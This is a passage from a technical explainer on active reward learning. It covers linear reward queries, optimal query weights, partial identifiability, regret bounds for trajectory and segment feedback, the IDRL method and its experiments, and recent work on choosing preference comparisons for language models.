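f_A · r − f_B · r = v · r, where v = f_A − f_B.

With the foods in the order cherry, apple, corn, pear, v is (1, 1, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1, 0). This is the weight vector of the question "How much better is the apple than the corn?". In Lindner and colleagues' original version of the example, the robot can ask only for ratings of single foods. It needs two ratings instead of four, because the cherry and the pear don't affect the choice.

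Asking about the difference works even better. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the learner's priors for the foods are independent, each with variance 1, and that each answer has noise variance 1.

| Questions asked | Remaining variance of apple minus corn |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| One rating of the apple | 3/2 |
| One rating of each food | 1 |
| One question about the difference | 2/3 |
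| Two ratings of each food | 2/3 |

One question about the difference is as informative as four ratings here, assuming that people judge a difference as accurately as they judge a single food. If the noise variance instead grows with the number of states in the question, reaching 2 in this case, the difference question leaves a variance of 1, as two ratings would. That still saves a question, although the person has to think about two foods either way. The difference question would be no better than a single rating if its noise variance reached 6.

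### The best weights

If the learner could choose any weights at all, which would tell it the most about v · r? Let K be the covariance matrix of its current beliefs about the rewards and σ² the noise variance. By the update formula, a query with weights c leaves the variance of v · r at

v · Kv − (v · Kc)² / (c · Kc + σ²).

The best query makes the fraction as large as possible. Since larger weights always help when the noise is fixed, let c have a length of 1, meaning that the squares of its weights add up to 1. (For weights of 1 and −1, fixing the length has the same effect as letting the noise variance grow with the number of states.) Then σ² equals σ²(c · c), and the fraction becomes

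(c · Kv)² / (c · Mc), where M = K + σ²I.

Multiplying c by a constant no longer changes the fraction, so only the proportions of the weights matter. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(c · Kv)² ≤ (c · Mc)(Kv · M⁻¹Kv),

and the two sides are equal when c is proportional to M⁻¹Kv. The best weights are therefore proportional to

(K + σ²I)⁻¹Kv.

(For a length of L instead of 1, replace σ² with σ²/L².)

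If the learner is equally uncertain about every reward and its beliefs about them are independent, K is a multiple of the identity matrix. The formula then gives a multiple of v, so the best question is the difference between the two policies.

In other cases the best weights depend on the noise. With very little noise they are still close to v, because the answer is then close to the quantity the learner is trying to estimate. With a lot of noise they approach Kv, which puts more weight on the rewards the learner is unsure about.

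Suppose that earlier ratings have reduced the variance of the apple's reward to 0.1, while the corn's is still 1. With a noise variance of 1, the best weights for the apple and the corn are in the ratio 0.18 to −1, so the robot should ask mostly about the corn. The answer reduces the variance of the difference between the two rewards from 1.1 to 0.59. Asking for a rating of the corn alone does almost as well, reducing it to 0.60, while a question with equal and opposite weights of the same length reduces it only to 0.71.

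The best question can include a food that neither policy collects. If the apple, corn and pear each have a variance of 1, and the pear has a covariance of 0.5 with the apple, their best weights are in the proportion 0.93, −1 and 0.27, respectively. Including the pear helps very little, since it lowers the remaining variance only from 1 to 0.97.

Few of these ideal questions would make sense to a person, because two policies for a large grid may differ in hundreds of states, each with its own fractional weight. In practice, the learner chooses from a list of questions that people can answer, and the formula gives a limit on how much any question of the same length could achieve.

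### Weighing several things at once

Weighted sums can also help when the learner wants to know every reward. Statisticians have studied this under the name *weighing designs*. One example is weighing several objects on a balance with two pans. The typical error is the same whatever is on the balance, so putting all the objects on it every time, and changing which pan each one is in, gives more accurate results than weighing each object alone, for the same number of weighings. An object in the left pan has a weight of 1 in the sum, and an object in the right pan has a weight of −1.

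For the four foods, the questions would be:

| Cherry | Apple | Corn | Pear | Answer without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Adding all four answers cancels every food except the cherry, which appears four times, so its reward is 3.6/4 = 0.9. For the apple, the learner adds the first two answers and subtracts the others, which gives 2.4/4 = 0.6. Each estimate averages the errors of four answers, so if every answer has a noise variance of 0.01, each estimate has a variance of 0.0025. Getting the same accuracy from ratings would take 16 questions, four for each food.

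The whole benefit comes from the error staying the same size however many foods are in the question. This is true of a balance but may not be true of people. If the noise variance is proportional to the number of foods, the four sums are exactly as accurate as four ratings. If the standard deviation is proportional to the number of foods, the typical error is four times as large for a question about four foods, and the sums are worse than ratings. Each estimate then has a variance of 0.04, against 0.01 from a rating.

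### What the answers cannot reveal

The weight vectors of the questions asked so far form the rows of a matrix C. Without noise, the answers are Cr. If Cz = 0, the rewards r and r + z give the same answers, so the learner can't tell them apart. All such vectors z make up the *null space* of C. With four foods and one question, the null space has three dimensions. It loses one dimension each time the learner asks a question whose weights aren't a linear combination of the weights it has already used.

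A learner that uses a Gaussian process still estimates every reward, because its prior supplies the information that the answers leave out. Suppose the only answer it has received is that the cherry and the apple together are worth 1.5, and its prior was independent and identical for every food. With negligible noise, it estimates both at 0.75, although the true rewards are 0.9 and 0.6.

Many reward changes in the null space don't affect the choice between two policies. To compare the policies, the learner needs only v · r, so a hidden change z doesn't affect the comparison if v · z = 0. After the single question about apple minus corn, the learner doesn't know the cherry's reward, the pear's reward, or the general level of the apple's and corn's rewards, but none of these affects the choice between A and B. In general, the answers determine the difference in value between two policies whenever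 v is a linear combination of the rows of C.

Adding the same number k to every reward doesn't change any answer about the difference between two clips of equal length. It also doesn't change the best policy if all trips have the same length N, since every return rises by kN, or if trips are endless and discounted, since every return rises by k/(1 − γ). But it can change the best policy when some trips end sooner than others. Suppose one trip takes two steps and collects the cherry, for a total of 0.9, and another takes four steps and collects the apple, for 0.6. If the learner's estimates are all 0.5 too high, the totals become 1.9 and 2.6, and the robot chooses the slower trip with the worse food. A single accurate rating would reveal the shift.

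**States that every trip visits together.** If a corridor always leads from square X to square Y, asking about whole trips gives only the total reward of the two squares. Moving 0.2 of reward from Y to X changes neither the answers nor the returns. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same is true of raising X's reward by 0.09 and lowering Y's by 0.1, because the robot always reaches Y one step after X. The robot would gain nothing by asking about X alone unless somebody later opened a door between the two squares.

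Suppose the person gives the total for each plan, 1.5 for A and 1.2 for B. Raising the cherry's reward by 0.4 and lowering the apple's and the corn's by 0.4 each leaves both totals unchanged, because the robot receives 0.4 more at the cherry and 0.4 less at the next step, whichever way it goes. This kind of change is called potential shaping.

*Potential shaping* is the general form of this trade. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a trip of n moves the potentials of the states in between cancel, and the discounted total changes by

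γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the first state and sₙ the last. If the potential is zero wherever trips end, or the trip never ends and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. All trips from the same starting state gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In the food example, the cherry has a potential of 0.4 and everything else has 0. For endless trips, a constant shift is also a case of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state.

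A clip that starts or stops partway through a trip can reveal the potentials. For example, if the person rates the cherry alone at 0.9, the learner can rule out a reward of 1.3 for it.

### What other kinds of feedback leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what a learner could discover from several kinds of feedback if it had unlimited data. They allowed the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state, and assumed the learner had the right model of how people answer.

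| Feedback | What stays unknown with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Exact totals of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Logistic choices between whole trajectories | The same, except that the potential in the starting states can be any number they all share |
| Logistic choices between clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible moves |
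| Error-free choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same as for logistic choices between whole trajectories, and also the scale of the rewards |
| The best policy, showing every best action in every state | Any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best |

The probability of each logistic choice depends on the size of the difference in return. With enough repetitions, the learner can work out that difference exactly, so these choices reveal as much as numerical answers about the same differences. The result for clips also requires a very wide range of questions, including comparisons of a single move with an empty clip. If all the clips have the same length, the learner cannot detect a constant added to every reward.

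Error-free choices between single foods reveal only the order of their rewards, which may not be enough to determine the best action. Suppose the robot must choose between an apple and a coin toss that yields a cherry or a pear. The apple's true reward is 0.6 and the coin toss averages 0.5, so the apple is better. If the apple were worth 0.4, the order of the foods would be the same but the coin toss would be better. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of feedback are enough to find the best policy in the environment where the learner collected them, except error-free comparisons when outcomes depend on chance.

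Their conclusion doesn't extend to new environments. A robot that has asked only about apple minus corn will have to ask again if somebody puts the pear within reach. The learner in the potential-shaping example may believe the apple is worth 0.2 and the cherry 1.3. These values do no harm while every route to the apple passes the cherry, but they could mislead it once there is another route.

Rewards that depend on where a move ends can cause a more severe problem. Suppose a jump is worth 0.6 if the robot lands on a mat and 0.3 if it lands on the floor, and each happens half the time. A person asked for the expected value of jumping would say 0.45. Rewards of 0 for the mat and 0.9 for the floor fit this answer equally well. In another room, where the robot lands on the mat 90% of the time, jumping is worth 0.57 under the true rewards but would be worth 0.09 under the alternative rewards.

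Skalse and colleagues prove that if feedback is based only on expected returns of this kind, the learned reward can take any value wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ. This problem doesn't arise when the person gives totals for trips they watched, because they saw where the robot landed, or when rewards depend only on the current state.

### Measuring the damage

Whether the answers identify a difference in return is a yes-or-no question. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose measuring how large a loss the missing information could cause. They consider every reward function that fits the feedback, find the worst loss for each possible decision, and choose the decision whose worst loss is smallest. Their framework covers linear reward queries. One of their examples of feedback is that a state–action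 pair is worth 80% of the return of some trajectory, which is a query with an answer of 0.

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Lazzati and Metelli assume, and that the person has said only that the cherry and the apple are worth 1.5 together. The cherry can't be worth more than 1, so the apple is worth at least 0.5. The corn could be worth anything from 0 to 1, so apple minus corn lies between −0.5 and 1. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.25, which could be off by up to 0.75. Compared with the best policy, the robot could lose up to 0.5 by following policy A and up to 1 by following policy B, so it should choose A, although B might turn out to be better.

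The robot then learns that the corn and the pear are worth 0.4 together. The corn is now worth at most 0.4, and the apple is worth between 0.1 and 1 more than the corn. Policy A is certainly better, even though neither question compared the apple with the corn and the exact difference is still unknown. A robot using the row test from the null space would have kept asking.

This method is cautious because it protects against the worst case without needing a prior over the rewards. It treats a corn reward of 1 as seriously as a corn reward of 0.3, even if the learner has good reason to think that 1 is unlikely. A Gaussian process can use such knowledge, but the quality of its estimates depends on the quality of its prior.

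### Learning from totals

Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data. Other theoretical work studies how fast an agent can learn from a limited number of totals. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study an agent that makes n trips of H steps each. After each trip, it sees the states it visited, the actions it took and the total reward, but not the reward of any single step. It can't recover the separate rewards from one total, but after many different trips it can estimate them by least squares, using the number of visits to each state–action pair as the weights in each total. Because it counts its actual visits, it doesn't need to know the policy's expected visitation frequencies.

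The usual measure of performance in this theory is *cumulative regret*, the total return the agent loses over n trips by not following the best policy. The bounds below use S for the number of states and A for the number of actions, and omit constants, logarithms and terms that matter only early on. An upper bound is a guaranteed limit on a particular algorithm's regret, while a lower bound is an amount of regret that every algorithm must incur on at least one problem.

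| Feedback | Environment | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip totals (Efroni and colleagues) | Known | SAH√n | |
| Trip totals (Efroni and colleagues) | Unknown | S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√n | |
| Segment totals (Du and colleagues) | Known | SA√(Hn) | √(SAHn) |
| Segment totals, reward linear in d features (Liu and colleagues) | Known | d√(Hn) | d√(Hn) |

Every bound grows with √n, so the average loss per trip shrinks towards zero. The first algorithm in the table needs an optimisation that is too hard to compute in general. Efroni and colleagues therefore also give a practical version that adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the estimates are less certain, and then plans as if the noisy rewards were correct. When the environment is known, its bound is worse by a factor of √(SA).

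Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, asked whether the agent learns faster if somebody divides each trip into m equal segments and gives a total for each. Their upper bound depends on m only through a logarithm, and their lower bound doesn't depend on m at all, even though the agent receives m answers per trip instead of one.

This is because each step in their model adds its own independent error, with a variance of, say, 1. The total for a trip of H steps then has a variance of H. If the trip is split into m equal segments, each segment's total has a variance of H/m, and adding the m totals gives the trip's return with a variance of m × H/m = H again. Segment totals do show how the return divides between parts of the trip, which could help with other trips that share only some of those parts, but this doesn't change the overall rate.

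Du and colleagues' upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(SA), so these bounds alone don't rule out some benefit from segments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, close the gap for rewards that are linear in d features. In their simulations with segment totals, regret varied only mildly when 24-step trips were cut into anywhere from 1 to 24 segments.

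If each answer takes the same effort, these results favour asking for whole trips. An agent that asks about every step of a 100-step trip uses 100 times as many answers for little or no gain. The case for whole trips is stronger with the fixed noise in the definition of a linear reward query, because one total has a variance of σ², while the sum of m segment totals has a variance of mσ². Asking about shorter segments would be better if people's errors grew faster than the length of the clip, for example because they forget how a long trip began.

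Part of Du and colleagues' improvement on Efroni and colleagues' bound, a factor of √H, comes from planning the first trips as an experiment. The agent picks a mix of policies that measures the least well-measured combination of rewards as precisely as possible, which statisticians call an *E-optimal design*. This works only if some mix of policies reveals every reward. That condition fails if, for instance, the agent always visits two states together within the same segment.

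The guarantees are too loose to predict how many questions a real system would need. With 100 squares (S), four actions (A) and 40-step trips (H), the bound after n trips is SA√(Hn), ignoring constants and logarithms. It takes 6.4 million trips for this bound to fall to an average loss of 1 per trip. If ten features (d) determine the reward, the bound becomes d√(Hn) and the number falls to 4,000 trips. Most of the saving comes from assuming that similar states have similar rewards, which is the assumption a kernel encodes.

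Shorter segments help enormously when the person gives only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Du and colleagues assume that the chance of a thumbs up follows a logistic curve in the segment's total. A 100-step trip with a reward of 0.5 at each step has a total of 50, and the person will approve of it practically every time. They will also approve of a trip with 0.4 at each step, so the agent can't tell the two apart. For segments of five steps, the totals are 2.5 and 2, and the approval rates are 92% and 88%. The regret bound contains the factor

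exp(H · r_max / 2m),

where r_max is the largest possible reward. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the factor is about 72 billion for one segment and 3.5 for twenty. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth, and regret also rose steeply in simulations with fewer segments.

This problem is smaller for comparisons, because they depend only on the difference between the totals. Under the same logistic curve, a person approves of trips worth 50 and 49 almost equally often, but picks the better one 73% of the time when asked to choose.

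Liu and colleagues also studied thumbs-up feedback for segments of unequal length. A few long segments can dominate the regret bound, since each one adds a term that grows exponentially with its length. Segments of equal length gave the best bound under their analysis and the lowest regret in their simulations. They leave open whether a method could do better by choosing the cuts based on what happens during the trip.

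The agent can also learn from totals when the rewards change from trip to trip. For a known environment, *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives an algorithm with a regret of H²√(SAn), even if an adversary sets the rewards, and a lower bound of the same size. But the agent has to know which states each total covers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues that if the agent sees the total of each trip but not the states it visited, its worst-case regret grows exponentially with the length of the trip.

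## Which query should the learner ask next?

The formula for the best weights assumes that the learner can ask any question and already knows which two policies to compare. Usually the learner has to choose from a fixed list of questions and doesn't know which policies to compare, since even a small grid allows too many to compare them all. Lindner and colleagues introduced linear reward queries as part of *Information Directed Reward Learning* (IDRL), a method for this situation.

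### How the method works

IDRL repeats five steps:

1. The learner draws several complete reward functions from its current beliefs. A reward it is sure about hardly changes from one sample to the next, while an uncertain one changes a lot.
2. For each sampled reward function, it finds a policy with a high return, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. These policies are the candidates.
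3. It picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. From the list of permitted questions, it asks the one that should reduce this uncertainty most.
5. It updates its reward model with the answer and starts again.

Researchers call the first two steps *Thompson sampling*, after William Thompson, who published the idea in 1933. Lindner and colleagues usually drew five samples per round. The learner can stop after a fixed number of questions, and it then looks for the best policy under its mean estimate of the rewards.

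Lindner and colleagues give two reasons not to ask whichever question reveals most about which policy is best. First, the learner would need to keep a probability for every possible policy, which is generally infeasible. Second, it would waste questions on choices that hardly matter. If the apple is worth 0.600 and the corn 0.599, the learner would need a huge number of answers to find out which of policies A and B is better, and the robot would gain only 0.001.

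In the third step, the learner considers only how uncertain a difference is, not which policy is ahead. It would pick a difference with mean 3 and variance 1 over one with mean 0 and variance 0.5, although the first has only about a 0.1% chance of having the wrong sign. The sampling mostly prevents this, because a policy becomes a candidate only if it does best under one of the sampled reward functions.

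### From information to variances

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a quantity is. For a Gaussian quantity with variance s², it is

H = ½ log(2πe s²),

which rises with the variance. If the learner's beliefs form a Gaussian process, the difference in return between two policies is Gaussian with variance v · Kv, where v is the difference between their visitation frequencies and K the covariance matrix of the rewards. The third step therefore comes down to finding the pair with the largest v · Kv.

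The *information gain* of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the expected entropy after it. Here that equals

½ log(variance before / variance after).

The variance before the answer is the same for every question, so the best question is the one that leaves the smallest variance afterward. For a linear reward query, the learner can calculate this remaining variance with the formula used earlier to find the best weights, without considering the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question modeled with a logistic curve, the learner would have to work out its new beliefs after each possible answer and average the results.

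Suppose that policies A and B are the robot's only options, that its priors for the rewards of the four foods are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise variance is 1. The robot draws five reward functions. In one, the cherry, apple, corn and pear are worth 0.4, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so policy B is best. In another, they are worth 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, so policy A is best. (With five samples, there is a 94% chance that each policy is best in at least one.) As before, the difference between the two policies has a variance of 2. The robot then calculates how much of that variance would remain after each question.

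| Question | Variance of the answer | Remaining variance of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the cherry? | 2 | 2 |
| How good is the apple? | 2 | 3/2 |
| How good are the cherry and the apple together? | 3 | 5/3 |
| How much better is the apple than the corn? | 3 | 2/3 |
| How good are all four foods together? | 5 | 2 |

The robot asks how much better the apple is than the corn, and the person answers 0.3. The estimated difference rises from 0 to 0.2, and its variance is now 2/3, so the robot gives policy A a 60% chance of being better. Progress is slow because the assumed noise is large. With a noise variance of 0.01, the same answer would raise the chance to over 99%.

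With more than two policies, the robot must also choose which pair to start with. If the robot could also follow a policy C that collects the corn and the pear, the difference between A and C would have a variance of 4, because the two policies have no food in common. The other two pairs would each have a variance of 2, so the robot would start with A and C.

### Learning about every reward instead

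A learner could instead ask the question that gives the most information about all the rewards. For linear reward queries with equal noise, that is the question whose answer it is least able to predict, so it only has to compare the values in the middle column of the table. It would ask how good all four foods are together. The answer provides 1.16 bits of information about the rewards but none about whether A or B is better. The question about apple minus corn provides only 0.79 bits, but all of that information is relevant to the choice between A and B.

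If the robot can ask only for ratings, the four foods start out equal by this measure. The robot asks for a rating of each food before repeating any, so it asks about the cherry and the pear, which IDRL skips.

Learning about every reward has the practical advantage that, if the kernel is fixed, the learner can write all its questions in advance and give them to the person together. This is possible because the variances don't depend on the answers. IDRL can't do this because its candidate policies change as the answers come in.

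### Measuring one thing to optimise another

The robot needs to estimate the returns of policies but may be able to ask only about single foods. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in drug discovery, where a laboratory may be able to test compounds and doses that would be unsafe for patients, and uses the results to choose among the safe ones. In another example, a bartender lets a customer taste cheap whiskies before recommending an expensive one.

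Both are transductive linear bandit problems, in which the learner measures some weighted sums of hidden numbers to find the largest sum in another set. For the robot, the hidden numbers are the rewards, the measurements are the permitted questions, and the sums it compares are the values of the policies.

Fiez and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average number of measurements that any method needs. With two options and a noise variance of 1, it is

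log(1/(2.4δ)) · V / gap²,

where δ is the permitted probability of picking the wrong option and the gap is the true difference in value. V describes how well the available measurements fit the problem: after n measurements, divided up in the best possible way, the estimated difference has a variance of V/n. (With more options, the bound depends on the rival that is hardest to tell apart from the best one.)

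The gap between policies A and B is 0.3. If the robot can only ask for ratings, it should split them evenly between the apple and the corn, which gives V = 4. Spreading them evenly over all four foods would double V to 8, because half the answers would be about the cherry and the pear. With V = 4, the robot needs at least 94 ratings on average to be right 95% of the time. If it can ask for the difference directly, V is 1 and the bound falls to 24 questions.

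Their algorithm, RAGE, comes within logarithmic factors of the lower bound. In each round, it divides its measurements to reduce the uncertainty in the least certain difference between the remaining options, then discards any option that is clearly worse than another. They also show that a plan fixed in advance can need d times as many measurements as an adaptive one, where d is the number of hidden values, so giving people a complete list of questions at the start can mean asking many more.

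Lindner and colleagues show that IDRL is closely related to RAGE when the prior is very wide and rewards are linear in features. RAGE plans a whole round of questions at a time, while IDRL picks each question based on all the answers so far. IDRL also finds its plausible policies by sampling, whereas RAGE finds them by discarding the worse ones. IDRL doesn't inherit RAGE's guarantee.

A related problem, *linear partial monitoring*, also separates what the learner observes from its objective, but every choice incurs a loss. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes a toy version called apple tasting. A seller can taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten, but then can't sell it. If the seller sells it untasted, it may be rotten, and the seller never finds out.

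The same researchers had worked out how fast the losses add up in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020). Apart from trivial cases, there are three possibilities when the number of options is finite:

- If the learner can compare the plausible options using only what it observes while choosing plausible options, its total loss over n rounds grows like √n.
- If it sometimes has to choose an option that it knows to be bad, the loss grows like n^(2/3).
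- If its observations can never reveal some relevant difference, the loss grows in proportion to n.

If the robot has to give up a trip each time it asks about apple minus corn, it faces the second case, and its loss after a million trips is on the order of 10,000. If the person instead rates every trip the robot makes, the loss is on the order of 1,000. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.

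Their algorithm balances the two aims by minimising the squared expected loss divided by the information gained. IDRL needs to consider only the information gained, because it assumes that all questions are equally burdensome and that only the learner's final policy matters. Lindner and colleagues note that one of the measures of information in the 2020 paper is equivalent to theirs.

### Small worlds and a driving task

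Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL in 2021 on tasks ranging from small grids to simulated robots. In every experiment, a program answered the questions using a true reward function hidden from the learner. The results therefore show how well IDRL chooses questions when the answers follow a known rule, but not how it would work with people.

In the grid worlds described earlier, the agent had to find the object with the highest reward, and randomly placed walls could put some objects out of reach. The learner could ask for a rating of any square or a comparison of any two. Over 30 runs with each kind of question, IDRL found better policies than four other methods did with the same small number of questions. One method chose questions at random, and another chose the question expected to give the most information about all rewards. *Expected improvement*, which can be used only with ratings,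 chose questions to find ratings higher than any so far. *Expected policy divergence* chose the question expected to change the current policy most.

Two smaller worlds show why the competing methods waste questions. One is a chain of 20 states. In the first ten, both of the agent's actions move it to the right, so knowing the rewards there can't help it choose. The other is a path that forks into two branches. Every state on one branch is worth 0.8. The other branch has a lower average but contains a state worth more than 0.8. The agent wanders at random along whichever branch it takes, so it should choose the one with the higher average. A learner that looks for the highest single reward concentrates on the wrong branch.

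IDRL found better policies than its rivals in these worlds, but its estimates of the rewards over all states were usually worse because it had not asked about states that didn't matter for finding a good policy. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may therefore not be the best choice for learning a reward model that works in other environments. They suggest that a future version could aim for good policies across a range of environments.

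In the driving task, a car shares a three-lane motorway with another car that changes lanes. The reward depends on four features, such as the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, plus a constant. The researchers sampled 200 reward functions, found a policy for each, and let the learner ask for a comparison of any two, which makes 19,900 possible questions. The simulated answers followed the linear link. IDRL had the lowest policy regret, but its advantage over seeking information about all rewards was small. This is probably because there were few unknowns and most of them affect almost any way of driving, so there was little the learner could safely ignore.

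The driving test also included *maximum regret*, an earlier method designed for comparing policies. It did worse than its inventors had reported, and Lindner and colleagues couldn't find out why because the inventors hadn't released their code. This comparison therefore deserves less weight than the others.

### Twenty questions in a corridor

The clearest results come from two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", which had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner asked for ratings of short clips from a fixed policy that explored the whole corridor. The table shows the policy regret after 20 questions, where lower is better. The last four rows differ in how often IDRL renewed its candidate policies.

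| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about all rewards | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, 20 updates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 |

The reported margins of error are between 0.5 and 1, so IDRL's advantage is far too large to be due to chance. Choosing queries for information about all rewards worked no better than choosing them at random. The reward model has 39 unknown weights, and 20 answers can determine at most 20 combinations of them, so a learner that tries to learn everything cannot succeed. IDRL first asked about clips near the start of the corridor, then about clips farther along as its policies got further.

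The three methods compared with IDRL in this table don't account for how the robot moves through its environment. Expected policy divergence, which accounts for this, was too slow to run here, and maximum regret can't use ratings of clips. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to ask about states that matter for the policy, but not that IDRL is the best way to find them.

IDRL also takes much more computing time. When it updated the candidates after every question, a run took about 40 hours for either robot, compared with two or three hours for the other methods. Updating the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant. Much of the remaining time is spent choosing which question to ask. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how expensive the person's answers are. For 20 ratings of short clips, it would often be cheaper to ask for more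 ratings.

### The neural-network version

For larger tasks, Lindner and colleagues used the neural network and Laplace approximation described earlier. The questions were comparisons of 40-step clips, and the simulated answers followed the logistic curve, so the results test the same way of choosing questions but aren't evidence about linear reward queries. The learner received 1,400 answers in each of eight standard simulated control tasks, with five runs per task.

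On average across the eight tasks, IDRL learned good policies faster than choosing queries at random or choosing them for information about all rewards. On individual tasks, it did clearly better with a one-legged hopping robot and about the same with a two-legged walker. It did worse than random choice with a running robot called HalfCheetah, even though the researchers had used that task to tune their settings.

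Part of the difference may come from which clips were available rather than how each method chose among them. IDRL had clips from its three candidate policies as well as its current best policy, while the other methods had clips only from the current policy. Without the extra clips, IDRL usually did worse, but it did better on the swimming task. An IDRL run took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods.

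### A guarantee for good-or-bad labels

IDRL comes with no bound on the number of questions it needs. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove one for a simpler problem. The agent first explores without feedback, then chooses some of the state–action pairs it has seen and asks a person to label each as good or bad. The true reward of each pair is either 1 or 0, and the person gives the right label with probability more than ½ + Δ. For example, if the person is right at least 80% of the time on every pair, Δ is about 0.3.

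Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most

H · dim² / Δ²,

where H is the number of steps in a trip and dim measures how complicated the person's labelling rule can be. For a rule based on a weighted sum of d features, dim is at most proportional to d.

The bound doesn't depend on how close the agent's policy must be to the best one, because each reward has only two possible values. Once the learner has enough answers to tell good from bad everywhere, its reward function is exactly right. A more accurate policy does require the agent to explore for longer, but exploring takes none of the person's time. If rewards could be any number, as in a linear reward query, the estimates would always contain some error, and a more accurate policy would generally require more answers.

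Kong and Yang ask about the state-action pair on which two labelling rules differ most, considering only rules that are still close to each other on the questions chosen so far. This reduces uncertainty about every reward the agent might encounter, whether or not it matters for the policy. The learner can choose all its questions before it receives any answers, as it can with information about all rewards.

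In the simulation, this method needed about 70 questions to find a policy within 0.02 of the best, compared with about 200 for a method that didn't select its questions. When the answers were more reliable, with a Δ of 0.1 instead of 0.02, the same number of questions gave an average error of 0.005 instead of 0.05. The bound is far too loose to predict how many questions are needed. With 40 steps, ten features and a Δ of 0.3, it gives about 44,000, ignoring constant factors.

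### Choosing questions for language models

Recent work on choosing questions concentrates on language models, where the policy is the model itself and the usual question is which of two responses to a prompt is better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two conditions for a comparison to be informative under the logistic curve. The responses must differ a lot in their features, and the outcome must not be close to certain. Only the first condition matters for a linear reward query, because its noise has the same variance whatever the answer. According to the survey, these calculations rely on local approximations to the reward model, and nobody has fully studied how good the approximations are for neural networks.

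*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about pairs of responses that are almost equally good, since their order is the hardest to predict. Its guarantee on the number of labels adapts to the difficulty of each problem. Its authors believe this is the first guarantee of its kind.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by experiment in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from 30 language models, used different rules to choose one pair per prompt, and had another language model judge which response was better. They used each set of judgements to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains directly on the preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. The table shows the improvement in benchmark scores over the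 starting model.

| How the learner chose each pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was no better than random choice for the reward model, and worse for the fine-tuned model. Choosing comparisons with a large gap was best for both. With this rule or a similar one, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a clear difference in quality gives a less noisy training signal than a choice between two good answers. As in the grid worlds, the questions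 that best reduce uncertainty about the rewards don't necessarily lead to the best policy. But IDRL's focus on plausibly best policies may not carry over to DPO, since choosing pairs of likely best responses also did badly.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting queries instead of choosing them at random. They trained four language models, with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on comparisons of the models' own responses. Their method selected prompts to which the model's responses were least predictable, then pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in reward. Models trained this way beat the starting model no more often than those trained on random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Selection did help to stabilise one of the smaller models, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained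 on random pairs.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Responses from 30 different models vary widely in quality, which gives a good selection rule more to choose from than the similar responses of a single model. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters. Both teams used automated judges, so their results, like those of the 2021 experiments, don't show how much human effort choosing questions well would save.

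None of these four works uses queries for weighted sums. Even numerical answers to comparisons are rare. Kirschner and colleagues remarked in 2023 that learning from the size of a difference, rather than from a yes or a no, had received relatively little attention. The judge in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment rates each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, then averages the four ratings. A learner could use that average as a rating of a single state, or subtract two averages to answer a difference query, but the researchers kept only which of the two responses had the higher average.

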